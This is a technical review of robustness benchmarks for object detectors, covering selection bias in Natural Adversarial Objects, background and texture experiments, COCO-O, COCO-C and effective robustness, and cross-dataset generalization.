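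Correcting the COCO score does not change the NAO scores, where D7 and Faster R-CNN are still level. But that comparison is unfair to D7, because NAO includes only photographs on which D7 made an error.

This selection bias can be strong. Suppose detectors A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, and a researcher builds a test set from the 100 on which A fails. A gets 0% of this set right. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B fails on about 10 of the 100 and gets about 90% right, even though the two detectors are equally accurate on the full collection.

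If B instead fails on 40 of the 100, it fails four times as often there as on the full collection, so the two detectors must share some weaknesses. A's score of 0% still results from how the 100 were selected.

Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO) consists of photographs selected because EfficientDet-D7 made a confident error on them. D7 scores above zero on NAO only because one such error was enough for a photograph to be included, and D7 may have detected everything else in it correctly.

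EfficientDet-D4, a smaller detector from the same family, provides the best check on the size of the bias. *EfficientDet* describes how to scale up a single design by enlarging the backbone, the later layers and the input image together. D4 has 21 million parameters and takes images 1,024 pixels wide, while D7 has 52 million and takes images 1,536 pixels wide. D7 beats D4 by 4.1 points on COCO but trails it by 1.4 points on NAO, or by 3.0 with unknown objects excused. Selection bias would produce such a reversal, but a single pair of models can't rule out other causes, such as the difference in image size.

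D4 keeps 30.4% of its COCO score on NAO. If D7 kept the same share, it would score 16.2 instead of 13.6. On this estimate, the bias accounts for about 2.6 of the 39.8 points that D7 lost.

The true effect is probably larger, because D4 isn't a neutral comparison. Counting errors on unknown objects lowers the score of each of the three EfficientDets by about half, compared with 38% to 43% for the other four detectors. D2 and D4 have the same basic design and training data as D7, so they probably repeat more of the errors that put photographs into NAO.

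The results for RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are better evidence that the difficulty of NAO is not just a quirk of D7. These detectors are outside the EfficientDet family and were not used to choose the photographs, yet their scores are 60% to 72% lower on NAO than on COCO. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern with classifiers, when DenseNet-121 failed on nearly all of the photographs selected using ResNet-50. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, so their common training data is an obvious candidate for the cause.

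The scores do not show that the other detectors make the same errors as D7 on the same photographs. Lau and colleagues don't report how many of the other detectors also label the shark an airplane, or how often any two detectors agree on a wrong label. These counts would be more direct evidence of shared failures than a fall in mAP.

### Did progress on COCO carry over?

The claim that newer detectors are no more robust can be tested again without D7, and with 37.0 as the COCO score of Faster R-CNN. When unknown objects are not counted against the detectors, the remaining six rank in much the same order on NAO as on COCO, so better detectors do tend to be better at the known objects in NAO. D4 and D2 are the top two on both datasets, and YOLOv3 is last on both. The main exception is RetinaNet, which is third on COCO and fifth on NAO.

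On overall mAP, D4 leads Mask R-CNN by 11.4 points on COCO but trails it by 0.2 on NAO, because D4 loses more to unknown objects. Progress on COCO might not have made detectors any less likely to label objects they had no class for. Selection bias might also explain the result again, since D4 is closely related to the source model. Six detectors are too few to decide between these explanations.

The results show only that detectors with higher COCO scores do not keep a larger share of their score on NAO. This is a weaker claim than that of Lau and colleagues, who say roughly that improvements in modelling do not help.

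### Fewer objects, lower scores

A detector could have a lower mAP on NAO than on COCO without behaving any worse, because NAO has far fewer objects to find. The preprint's annotations average about 1.25 known objects per photograph, compared with 7.4 in COCO.

With four airplanes in the test set, two false positives ranked above every correct detection gave an average precision of 0.67. With only one airplane, the same two errors give 1/3 (0.33), even though the detector again finds every airplane.

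The effect is large at the scale of the real datasets. COCO's validation set has 1,932 cars in 5,000 photographs, and NAO has 707 cars in 7,934. A hypothetical detector might find every car in both sets, but also make one false "car" detection in every tenth photograph, ranked above all the correct ones. On COCO it would make 500 such errors, and its average precision for cars would be 1,932/2,432, or 0.79. On NAO it would make 793, and its average precision would be 707/1,500, or 0.47. Its score would be about 40% lower on NAO even though its error rate per photograph was the same.

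The low average comes mostly from images with no known object. Dataset Ninja counts 4,926 of these, or 62% of the images, in the version with 13,604 objects. The rest contain about 4.5 known objects on average.

Rare classes make the problem worse, since mAP gives all 80 classes equal weight. By Dataset Ninja's counts, the ten most common classes contain about 77% of the objects, and the other 70 average 44 objects each. In a class of that size, 44 high-ranking false positives are enough to halve the average precision of a detector that finds every object.

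Object density can't explain the whole loss, however. Additional false positives don't lower a detector's recall, but recall limits mAP, because precision counts as zero at any recall level the detector never reaches. D7's mean average recall on NAO is 40.8. Assuming Lau and colleagues calculated it in the usual way, D7 would score at most about 41 mAP even with all its false positives removed, which is still about 12 points below its COCO score. Those 12 points reflect known objects that D7 missed, mislabelled or boxed too loosely, and a shortage of objects does not cause such errors.

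Separating the remaining effects would require a control set of randomly chosen OpenImages photographs, annotated the same way and with equally few known objects. Lau and colleagues report no such comparison. D7 would probably score below 53.4 on the control set too, and only the further drop from that score to 13.6 would be due to how NAO's photographs differ from random ones.

NAO is good evidence that detectors make confident errors on plainly visible objects in ordinary photographs, and that detectors of different designs share some of the weakness behind these errors. Lau and colleagues kept only photographs with such an error, so users can't estimate from NAO how often these errors occur.

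## Experiments that change texture, background and context

Lau and colleagues ran four analyses to find out why detectors fail on the photographs in NAO. They conclude that detectors rely too heavily on local texture, the fine surface pattern of an object, and too little on its surroundings. On this account, a detector labels a shark "airplane" because parts of the shark resemble parts of an airplane, and the surrounding water does not lower the detector's confidence.

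### A map of where COCO has few photographs

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. Lau and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on the larger version of ImageNet to compute embeddings of 2,048 numbers for photographs from OpenImages, COCO and NAO. They then plotted the photographs in two dimensions with UMAP, a method for reducing the number of dimensions in such data.

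Some regions of the map held many OpenImages photographs but few COCO photographs, and NAO photographs were common there. Three clusters in these regions each had a typical error: fish labelled "bird", insects labelled "umbrella" and vans labelled "truck". Lau and colleagues call the regions blind spots and attribute them to the way COCO's creators searched for photographs.

The map is consistent with the idea that detectors fail where they had little training data, but it doesn't test that idea. NAO's photographs come from OpenImages, and even a random sample of OpenImages would have a larger share of its images in these regions than COCO does. Suppose underwater scenes made up 0.5% of COCO but 5% of both OpenImages and NAO. Underwater photographs would then be no more likely than others to cause a confident error. Testing the idea requires the failure rate in each region, which Lau and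 colleagues do not report.

The embeddings also describe whole photographs rather than single objects, and they come from a classifier, not the detector that failed. UMAP can distort densities as well. The van cluster may not be a blind spot, since COCO has no van class and the line between a large car and a small truck is partly convention.

### Six new backgrounds

To test how surroundings affect detection, Lau and colleagues ran Mask R-CNN on NAO and on COCO's validation set. They used the model's outlines to cut out the object detected with the highest confidence in each image and pasted it onto six backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. Mask R-CNN had made no detections with confidence above 0.1 in the empty backgrounds. They then matched the object's boxes in the original and new images and compared their confidence scores.

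The average change was low on both datasets, so Lau and colleagues infer that the model doesn't use the background to detect objects. However, the design makes a small change likely, because the object detected with the highest confidence in an image is probably the one whose detection depends least on the background. That object also may not be the reason the photograph was included in NAO. If Mask R-CNN's most confident detection is a diver beside the shark, the test measures a correct "person" detection.

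The matching step is a bigger problem, because an object that gets no box on the new background has no second score to compare. Lau and colleagues do not explain how they counted these objects. If the detector misses 20 of 100 objects on the new background and the other 80 keep their scores, the average change among the matched boxes is zero.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured both outcomes on five detectors, including RF-DETR and YOLO26. They took 1,079 COCO images with a single annotated object and replaced the backgrounds with photographs of real scenes. For each object o and type of scene p, they calculated how strongly the two go together:

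NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

Here P(o, p) is the share of images that show the object in that type of scene, P(o) is the share that show the object in any scene, and P(p) is the share that show that type of scene. This measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, runs from −1 for an object and a scene type that never occur together to 1 for a pair that always do. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

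Changing the background increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. In the 20% of cases where object and scene matched worst, the share of objects with a reasonably placed candidate box of any score fell by 22.5%. Among objects that had such a box before and after the change, the average top score fell by only 3.3%. In the other 80% of cases, it changed by less than 1%. Lau and colleagues may therefore be right that the background hardly affects the score of a surviving box, but may have overlooked most of the background's effect.

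Cutting and pasting an object can itself disturb a detector, so Zlotnikov and colleagues tried other ways of blending the object into the scene and found the same trends. They also sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how well each object matched its scene. In the worst-matching fifth, the detectors' average precision was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle fifth, and the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects. Objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, so this check can't isolate the effect of context, but it makes it unlikely that the trends came only from pasting.

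Detectors also did somewhat worse on the best-matching fifth than on the middle fifth, in both the pasted and the unaltered images, so a typical scene evidently does more than raise their confidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of appearances for an object in its usual setting, including its size and lighting, and do worse when a picture fits that range only partly. Another possible explanation for the unaltered photographs is that typical scenes, such as kitchens and streets, are more crowded.

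### An elephant in the living room

Context includes other objects as well as the background. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled it "chair". The pasted elephant also affected the detection of other objects. The detector missed a cup and a book that it had detected before, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

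To measure how common this is, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they paired the detector's original boxes with new boxes of the same class to maximise the total overlap, then divided that total by the number of boxes, so that missing or extra boxes lowered the score. They counted the scene as affected if the score fell below 0.5. This happened at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Much of the effect therefore comes from partly hidden objects, which are a known difficulty for detectors, though pasted objects also have a modest effect at a distance.

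A distant object can affect a detection because each feature in a detector's grid depends on a large area of the image, often larger than the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra":

- Blacking out everything outside the box left the label at "zebra".
- Also blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed it to "cat".
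- Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog".

This example is a single image, and black or noisy surroundings are unlike anything in COCO. The pasted objects also have unnatural cut edges, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. When they copied objects to another place in the same photograph, labels still changed, so the effect doesn't require an implausible combination such as an elephant among books. However, that test also left the cut edges in place.

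### Backgrounds in ImageNet-A

The strongest evidence that backgrounds cause errors on natural adversarial images comes from work on classifiers. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* argues that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and surrounded by clutter or in an unusual setting. The researchers mapped the regions that contributed most to a classifier's prediction in 100 randomly chosen images. In about 70% of the misclassified images, these regions did not overlap the object. For example, the classifier labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench", apparently because of the bridge.

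Volunteers then cropped 7,373 of the images to the object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping also enlarges the object, because the classifier resizes every input to the same dimensions, so the researchers repeated the test with each object kept close to its original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, which they attribute mainly to the removal of the background. The remaining 8 percentage points came mainly from the enlargement.

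ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so that model's accuracy started at zero and could only improve. Other models are a fairer test of cropping. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier, improved from 38.1% to 49.3% when the images were cropped. Cropping also enlarges the objects, so the researchers roughly offset this by giving the model the cropped images at 400×400 pixels and the originals at 600×600.

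But backgrounds don't explain all the errors. The researchers made another set from images that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600 images, while the best classifier tested scored 49.6% on the full set.

The ImageNet-A results are consistent with the small changes in confidence that Lau and colleagues found. A classifier has to give one label to the whole picture, so it must choose between the bridge and the lynx. A detector can put a box on each, and it is trained on boxes that show where the objects are. In the ImageNet-A study, a Faster R-CNN detector built on a ResNet-50 scored 10.2% when its most confident label was used as the answer, compared with 3.9% for the plain classifier at the same image size.

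The results of the experiments on detectors are also compatible when box scores, missing boxes and label changes are considered separately. Changing the surroundings has little effect on the scores of the remaining boxes, but it can remove boxes and sometimes change labels, so Lau and colleagues' broader claim that detectors are "insensitive to background change" doesn't hold. Context probably has less to do with the errors in NAO, though, because Zlotnikov and colleagues found mostly missed objects, whereas Lau and colleagues chose their photographs for confident wrong labels.

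### Which pixels contribute to the score

Lau and colleagues also looked for the influence of context without altering the photographs. They used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that assigns each input pixel a share of the model's output.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. It can be close to zero even for an important pixel, because a detector that is already certain of an airplane will hardly react to a slightly fainter tail. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an uninformative baseline image, such as a black one, and fading in the photograph while adding up the gradients. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula for pixel i of a photograph x, with baseline x′ and model output f:

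IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

The variable α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full photograph). All the pixels' contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline.

Lau and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 randomly chosen images, with f as EfficientDet-D4's class score for the most confident box. For most classes, more than half of the total contribution came from pixels inside the box. In a picture of a ceiling fan labelled "airplane", the contributions were concentrated on the blades rather than the lamp or the room.

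Finding that more than half of the score comes from inside the box is weak evidence that the detector ignores context, because that would still be true if a third came from the surroundings. The box also contains some background, which is what changed the prediction from cat to zebra. The baseline matters too, and Lau and colleagues don't state theirs. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a contribution of zero because its difference from the baseline, x_i − x′_i, is zero, so dark water around a shark would seem unimportant whatever its real effect.

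A pixel's attributed contribution also differs from how much the detector's score would drop without it. Suppose the airplane score is a × b, where a is the visibility of a fin and b is the blueness of the surroundings, both rising from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns half of the score to each, yet removing either one brings the score to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to this method, but that each fixes the path from the baseline to the image in advance. Finding out how the detector responds without the water therefore requires removing it from the image.

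### Three swaps inside the box

The evidence for texture comes from the fourth analysis. For each EfficientDet-D7 detection on COCO and NAO, Lau and colleagues swapped two random patches inside the box. They did this three times, which they considered enough to make the object barely recognisable by shape, then matched the new detections to the original box. They repeated the procedure ten times per detection and recorded the absolute change in confidence.

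Swapping patches lowered confidence only modestly, and a shark was still detected as an "airplane". Lau and colleagues take this as confirmation that detectors depend on texture and small parts. But the strength of this evidence depends on the patch size, which they do not give. Three swaps move at most six patches, which is two thirds of the object if each patch is a ninth of the box, but only one sixth if each is a thirty-sixth.

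*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) points out that shuffling smaller patches removes more of the overall shape but keeps the local texture. A large patch can move a whole fin with its shape intact, so the test can't distinguish a detector that recognises shark skin from one that recognises fins.

It also does not explain why these particular photographs fail. The change was also modest for most classes on COCO, where detectors are usually right. Detectors may rely on local detail in general, and make errors because of it only when an unfamiliar object shares a detail with a known class. This is plausible for the shark, but the swaps do not test it.

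### The texture-bias debate

The idea that networks rely more on texture than on shape comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, which analyse an image with small sliding filters. They used software to transfer the style of one picture to another, making 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's 22.1%. Training ResNet-50 on images with randomised textures raised its shape share to 81%, so the bias is not a fixed property of the architecture.

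Later work has criticised the images. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more area. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) faded the background texture to white, and every model tested shifted towards shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the images are hard to recognise. With all of ImageNet's labels allowed, CNNs named the shape class on average 4% of the time and the texture class 21%, so the well-known ratio of shape to texture answers describes a minority of their answers.

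In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time. They cut images into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
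|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a shuffle of all nine pieces, but only 28% with 36 smaller ones. Small pieces preserve texture, so a model that recognised objects by texture alone should have coped better with them. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. Swapping a few patches may leave enough local shape intact, which offers another explanation for the modest effect of three swaps on EfficientDet-D7, whose backbone is an EfficientNet.

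The comparison between shape and texture is slightly uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy more. They also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which is nearly the opposite of how NAO was made. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied much more on texture, so the result depends on the field.

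Kim and colleagues also fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture, but reach a similar conclusion about ResNet-50. They made images that contain only a shape or only a texture and recorded the rank r of the correct class among all the network's predictions. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, and its texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's preference was 0.49, very close to the neutral value of 0.5, compared with 0.77 on the older images in which shape and texture conflict. However, the shapes and textures come from different classes, such as clocks for shapes and strawberries for textures. The test also measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, which may not show which cue it follows when the two conflict.

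A general texture bias in CNNs is therefore doubtful, although older networks do depend more on local detail than people do. This makes the shark's fin a more likely explanation than its skin for the "airplane" detection, but all of these results come from classifiers. No published experiment seems to have tested an object detector by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately. In the closest experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated single objects within their scenes, and the five detectors kept on average only 57% of their average precision on these objects. However, rotation turns the texture along with the outline, so this test can't separate their effects. A more direct test would smooth the shark's skin in one copy of the photograph, cut its fin into small pieces in another, and check in which copy the detector stops reporting an airplane.

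## Benchmarks of known objects with an unfamiliar appearance

NAO mixes unknown objects with known ones, so a low score on it can have two different causes. Mao and colleagues built COCO-O to test detectors on known objects alone. Every annotated object belongs to one of COCO's 80 classes, but it may be sketched in pencil, tattooed on skin or seen through fog.

### Pictures chosen by theme

COCO-O has six themes, or "domains", ordered by how much of an object's usual colour, texture and shape remains. The last column gives the mAP of a Faster R-CNN that scores 37.4 on COCO.

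| Domain | Content | Images | Boxes | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain, snow, fog | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 |
| Painting | mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 |
| Handmade | origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | drawings on skin | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | line drawings | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 |
| All | | 6,782 | 26,624 | 16.4 |

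Mao and colleagues searched the internet for pictures using a theme plus a class, such as "cartoon + dog". To get busier pictures, they also combined classes, as COCO's creators had done, and searched for "cartoon + dog + car". They limited the number of images per search to keep the classes balanced. When a combination returned few pictures, such as "fog + bowl + tv", they tried several search engines.

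No detector's errors influenced this selection, so COCO-O has no source model, and comparing two detectors on it avoids the bias that affects EfficientDet-D7 on NAO. It also contains pictures that detectors handle well, so the score describes a whole theme, at least as search engines present it. However, the set covers only difficulties that someone thought of beforehand, which would not include a ceiling fan that a detector mistakes for an airplane.

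Another difference is that NAO's annotators removed drawings and billboards, whereas in most of COCO-O a drawing of a dog counts as a dog.

Faster R-CNN's scores fall across the domains in exactly the order Mao and colleagues had planned. Across the detectors they compared, weather was among the easier domains, and sketches and tattoos were the hardest, with most detectors scoring below 13 mAP on tattoos. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of important features such as colour. Colour alone is an unlikely explanation, since the classifiers Burgert and colleagues tested lost little accuracy without it. Tattoos also bend with the body, and the tattoo images average only 1.6 annotated objects, which can lower average precision as it does on NAO.

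Most detectors failed on characters from *The Powerpuff Girls* and *Dora the Explorer*, who should have been labelled "person". In a sample of pictures at a confidence threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN missed most of the objects. DETR found more but added wrong labels and meaningless boxes.

### COCO-C and its clean twins

COCO-C, the older test with synthetic corruptions, starts from COCO's 5,000 validation photographs. According to *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), software applies 15 corruptions to each photograph at five levels of severity, and the final score is the plain average over the 75 combinations.

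A tattoo of a dog has no clean version to compare it with, unlike a corrupted photograph. A detector's low score on tattoos could therefore partly reflect which objects people get tattooed and how large those objects appear in the picture.

Mao and colleagues object that software can't easily change an object's shape or pose and that it adds artefacts of its own. They also compared both sets with COCO using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features that a network computes from them. The distance was 132 for COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C. The loss in mAP was 55.7% on COCO-O and 49.8% on COCO-C, so the much larger distance went with only a slightly larger loss. (The detailed scores for Faster R-CNN, 37.4 and 16.4, give 56.1%.)

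Detectors' scores on COCO-C also follow their COCO scores more closely than their COCO-O scores do, so COCO-O adds more information to the COCO score.

### Effective robustness

A detector that is better in general will usually also do better on sketches. Effective robustness is meant to remove this general improvement and leave only what is specific to the unfamiliar pictures. Mao and colleagues plotted the COCO-O scores of 11 classic detectors against their COCO scores and fitted a straight line. Its slope was 0.45, so each additional point on COCO went with about 0.45 points on COCO-O. Their formula has no constant term:

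expected COCO-O mAP = 0.45 × COCO mAP

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO, so its expected score on COCO-O is 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8. It scores 16.4, so its effective robustness is about −0.4. DETR scores 42.0 on COCO, so its expected score is 18.9. It scores only 17.1, so its effective robustness is −1.8. DETR still leads Faster R-CNN by 0.7 points on COCO-O, but its expected lead, based on its 4.6-point lead on COCO, was about 2.1 points.

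Because the line passes through zero, the formula can also be written in terms of k, the share of its COCO score that a detector keeps:

effective robustness = COCO mAP × (k − 0.45)

Faster R-CNN keeps 44% of its COCO score and DETR keeps 41%. Two detectors that keep the same proportion of their COCO scores can still differ in effective robustness. One that scores 40 on COCO and keeps half has an effective robustness of 2, while one that scores 60 and keeps half has 3. Effective robustness is therefore best read alongside k when COCO scores differ widely. Differences of a few tenths probably mean little, because each result is a single score without an error estimate.

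### Backbones, necks and heads

Mao and colleagues used this measure to find out which part of a detector matters most. They started with a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and replaced one part at a time, keeping the training settings the same. These are some of the results:

| Part replaced | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.37 |
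| Backbone: Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 |
| Backbone: PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |
| Neck: PAFPN | 37.5 | 16.8 | −0.13 |
| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.00 |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | +0.02 |
| Head: separate branches for labels and boxes | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.62 |

Every new backbone helped, but no neck or head helped much. The NAS-FPN neck improved the COCO score while lowering the COCO-O score. The same pattern held for RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. Its effective robustness rose from +0.18 to +5.10 with the PVTv2-B2 backbone, and none of the three alternative heads improved it.

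The backbone seems to matter more than the head for unfamiliar pictures specifically, and not just because the new backbones are bigger improvements overall. ResNet-101 and the Cascade head allow a fairly even comparison. The Cascade head adds more on COCO (2.9 points against 2.0) but less on COCO-O (1.8 against 2.7).

Swin-T and PVTv2-B2 are both transformers. Whatever held DETR back, it was not the use of a transformer as such.

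### Why early detection transformers did badly

DETR and a later version, Deformable DETR (−1.49), had some of the lowest values in the comparison. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR might be tied too closely to COCO because it replaced hand-designed rules with learned ones. The cause could be the one-to-one pairing of objects and predictions during training, or the use of learned object queries instead of anchor boxes. They call the question unsolved.

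Their own results count against this explanation. Sparse R-CNN also learns its starting boxes and pairs each object with one prediction, yet with the same ResNet-50 backbone its effective robustness is +0.41, better than Faster R-CNN's. Detection transformers also did well with a stronger backbone, Swin-L. DINO, for example, kept 72% of its COCO score, while DyHead, a detector of the older kind, kept 63% with the same backbone.

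Two further designs change the pairing rule. *DETRs with Hybrid Matching* (2022) adds a second branch during training in which several queries share an object. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) drops one-to-one pairing and assigns predictions to objects by overlap, as older detectors do. If one-to-one pairing were the problem, both should beat DINO, which keeps it. With Swin-L, the first also kept 72% of its COCO score and the second kept 77%. These results are mixed support at best, and the comparison is not well controlled because all three detectors used additional training data that may have differed.

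A more recent comparison agrees with the Sparse R-CNN result. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large backbone unrelated to the detector DINO, lists two detectors built on another backbone, EVA-02. The one with a conventional Cascade head scores 63.6 on COCO-O, with an effective robustness of 34.7. The one with a detection transformer, Co-DETR, scores 63.7, with an effective robustness of 34.3. The two were not trained as a controlled pair, but any loss of robustness from the transformer design must be small here.

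Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) examined DETR's learned queries in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*. A single query produced about 7.5% of all confident detections, and discarding its output lowered the mAP of one version of DETR from 0.435 to 0.367. DETR therefore relies on its queries unevenly, but they measured this on ordinary COCO images, so it can't explain a weakness on sketches. DETR generally did worse than YOLOv5 on images with synthetic corruptions, although it did better on clean ones. It did better than both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN when a fifth of the image was blacked out, but that test used only 128 images.

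No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same detector twice, changing only the pairing rule or only the queries, and scores both versions on COCO-O. The scores would be worth comparing by domain, because DETR is weaker only on some of them. In bad weather, DETR scored 30.0 and Faster R-CNN 25.1, and DETR kept a larger share of its COCO score (71% against 67%). DETR fell behind on cartoons (12.3 against 13.9), sketches and handmade objects.

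### EfficientDet on two benchmarks

EfficientDet-D1 scored 40.2 on COCO and 22.0 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of +3.86. The larger D5 reached +5.44. Both kept about 55% of their COCO score on COCO-O, whereas Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 kept 45%. On NAO, however, Mask R-CNN kept 40%, more than the three EfficientDets tested there, which kept between 25% and 30%.

Part of the reversal comes from how NAO was made, since its photographs were selected using an EfficientDet model. Unknown objects account for another part. When they don't count against the detectors, EfficientDet-D2 and D4 keep 58% and 60% on NAO, much closer to Mask R-CNN's 65%. The tests also used different versions of EfficientDet, so the comparison assumes that these versions behave alike.

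Whether EfficientDet counts as robust depends on the input. COCO-O mainly tests whether a detector recognises known objects in odd forms, while NAO mainly tests whether it avoids confident false positives. These abilities may conflict, because a detector that labels a few pencil lines as an airplane may be more likely to label a shark as one. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to count false airplane detections in shark photographs for detectors with high and low scores on sketches.

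### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The gap that COCO-O was built to measure has closed for the largest models. The first two rows are from Mao and colleagues, and the others are from *DINOv3*.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| EVA (best in the 2023 comparison) | 64.2 | 57.8 | 90% |
| Co-DETR on EVA-02 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 97% |
| DETA on PEspatial | 65.3 | 64.0 | 98% |
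| Plain-DETR on DINOv3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 101% |

Chen and colleagues raised the DINOv3 detector's COCO-O score from 66.3 (their own measurement) to 66.5 by running a few of its layers repeatedly, which roughly doubled the computing time. The new score appears to be the highest published.

A detector that scores higher on cartoons and tattoos than on ordinary photographs may still be affected by the change in appearance. COCO-O averages 3.9 boxes per image, compared with 7.4 in COCO, and less crowded pictures are often easier. Mao and colleagues found that removing some of the single-object images hardly changed the scores of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, but those detectors were struggling to recognise the drawings. The simpler layout may matter more for a detector that recognises nearly all of them. Without the change in appearance, it might have scored well above 65.6 on such pictures.

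These pictures are also probably no longer unfamiliar. The DINOv3 backbone was trained on 1.7 billion images. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained an open-vocabulary detector on 15 million images from several large collections, including the web collection LAION, chosen to cover many domains. Both *WeDetect* and *LLMDet* (2025) include COCO-O among their tests. Collections of this kind almost certainly contain cartoons and paintings, and perhaps some of the images in COCO-O, which also came from the web. Mao and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, when large pre-trained models had already taken the lead. COCO-O still fairly tests whether a detector can handle sketches, but it no longer shows how these models handle unfamiliar images.

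The same DINOv3 detector does worse on COCO-C, scoring 54.9, which is 16% below its COCO score. Software corruptions are clearly harder for it than drawings and bad weather, whereas they were slightly easier for the old and much weaker Faster R-CNN. A plausible reason is that web collections contain many drawings but few badly corrupted photographs, though no experiment has isolated that cause.

### When the collection process changes as well

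COCO-O keeps COCO's class list and its method of searching the web for combinations of objects. A deployed detector, however, often faces a different camera, viewpoint and mix of objects at once. Cross-dataset tests, in which a detector is trained on one dataset and tested on another, come closer to these conditions.

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same Faster R-CNN design separately on four datasets. COCO and Objects365 show many kinds of everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K show streets from a vehicle. Such datasets have a distinctive look that people can notice. When 78 volunteers judged whether two pictures came from the same dataset, they were right 84% of the time.

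The detectors transferred poorly between datasets, and often much worse in one direction than in the other. Between COCO and Cityscapes, the mAP was 0.206 in one direction and 0.015 in the other, compared with 0.376 and 0.402 when training and test images came from the same dataset. The paper's table gives 0.206 as the COCO-trained detector's score on Cityscapes, but its text gives it as the Cityscapes-trained detector's score on COCO. The table is more plausible, because a detector trained only on street scenes has seen no indoor scenes, such as the kitchens in COCO.

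Different class lists complicate any such test, because an object labeled "car" in one dataset may be labeled "van" in another. Chakraborty and colleagues scored only the shared classes, then repeated the test after converting each predicted label to the most similar label in the test dataset. This conversion raised mAP by 0.012 to 0.036 in their main results, which leaves most of the gap. A separate analysis in the same paper reports much larger gains for some of the same pairs, so exactly how much of the gap comes from mismatched labels is uncertain.

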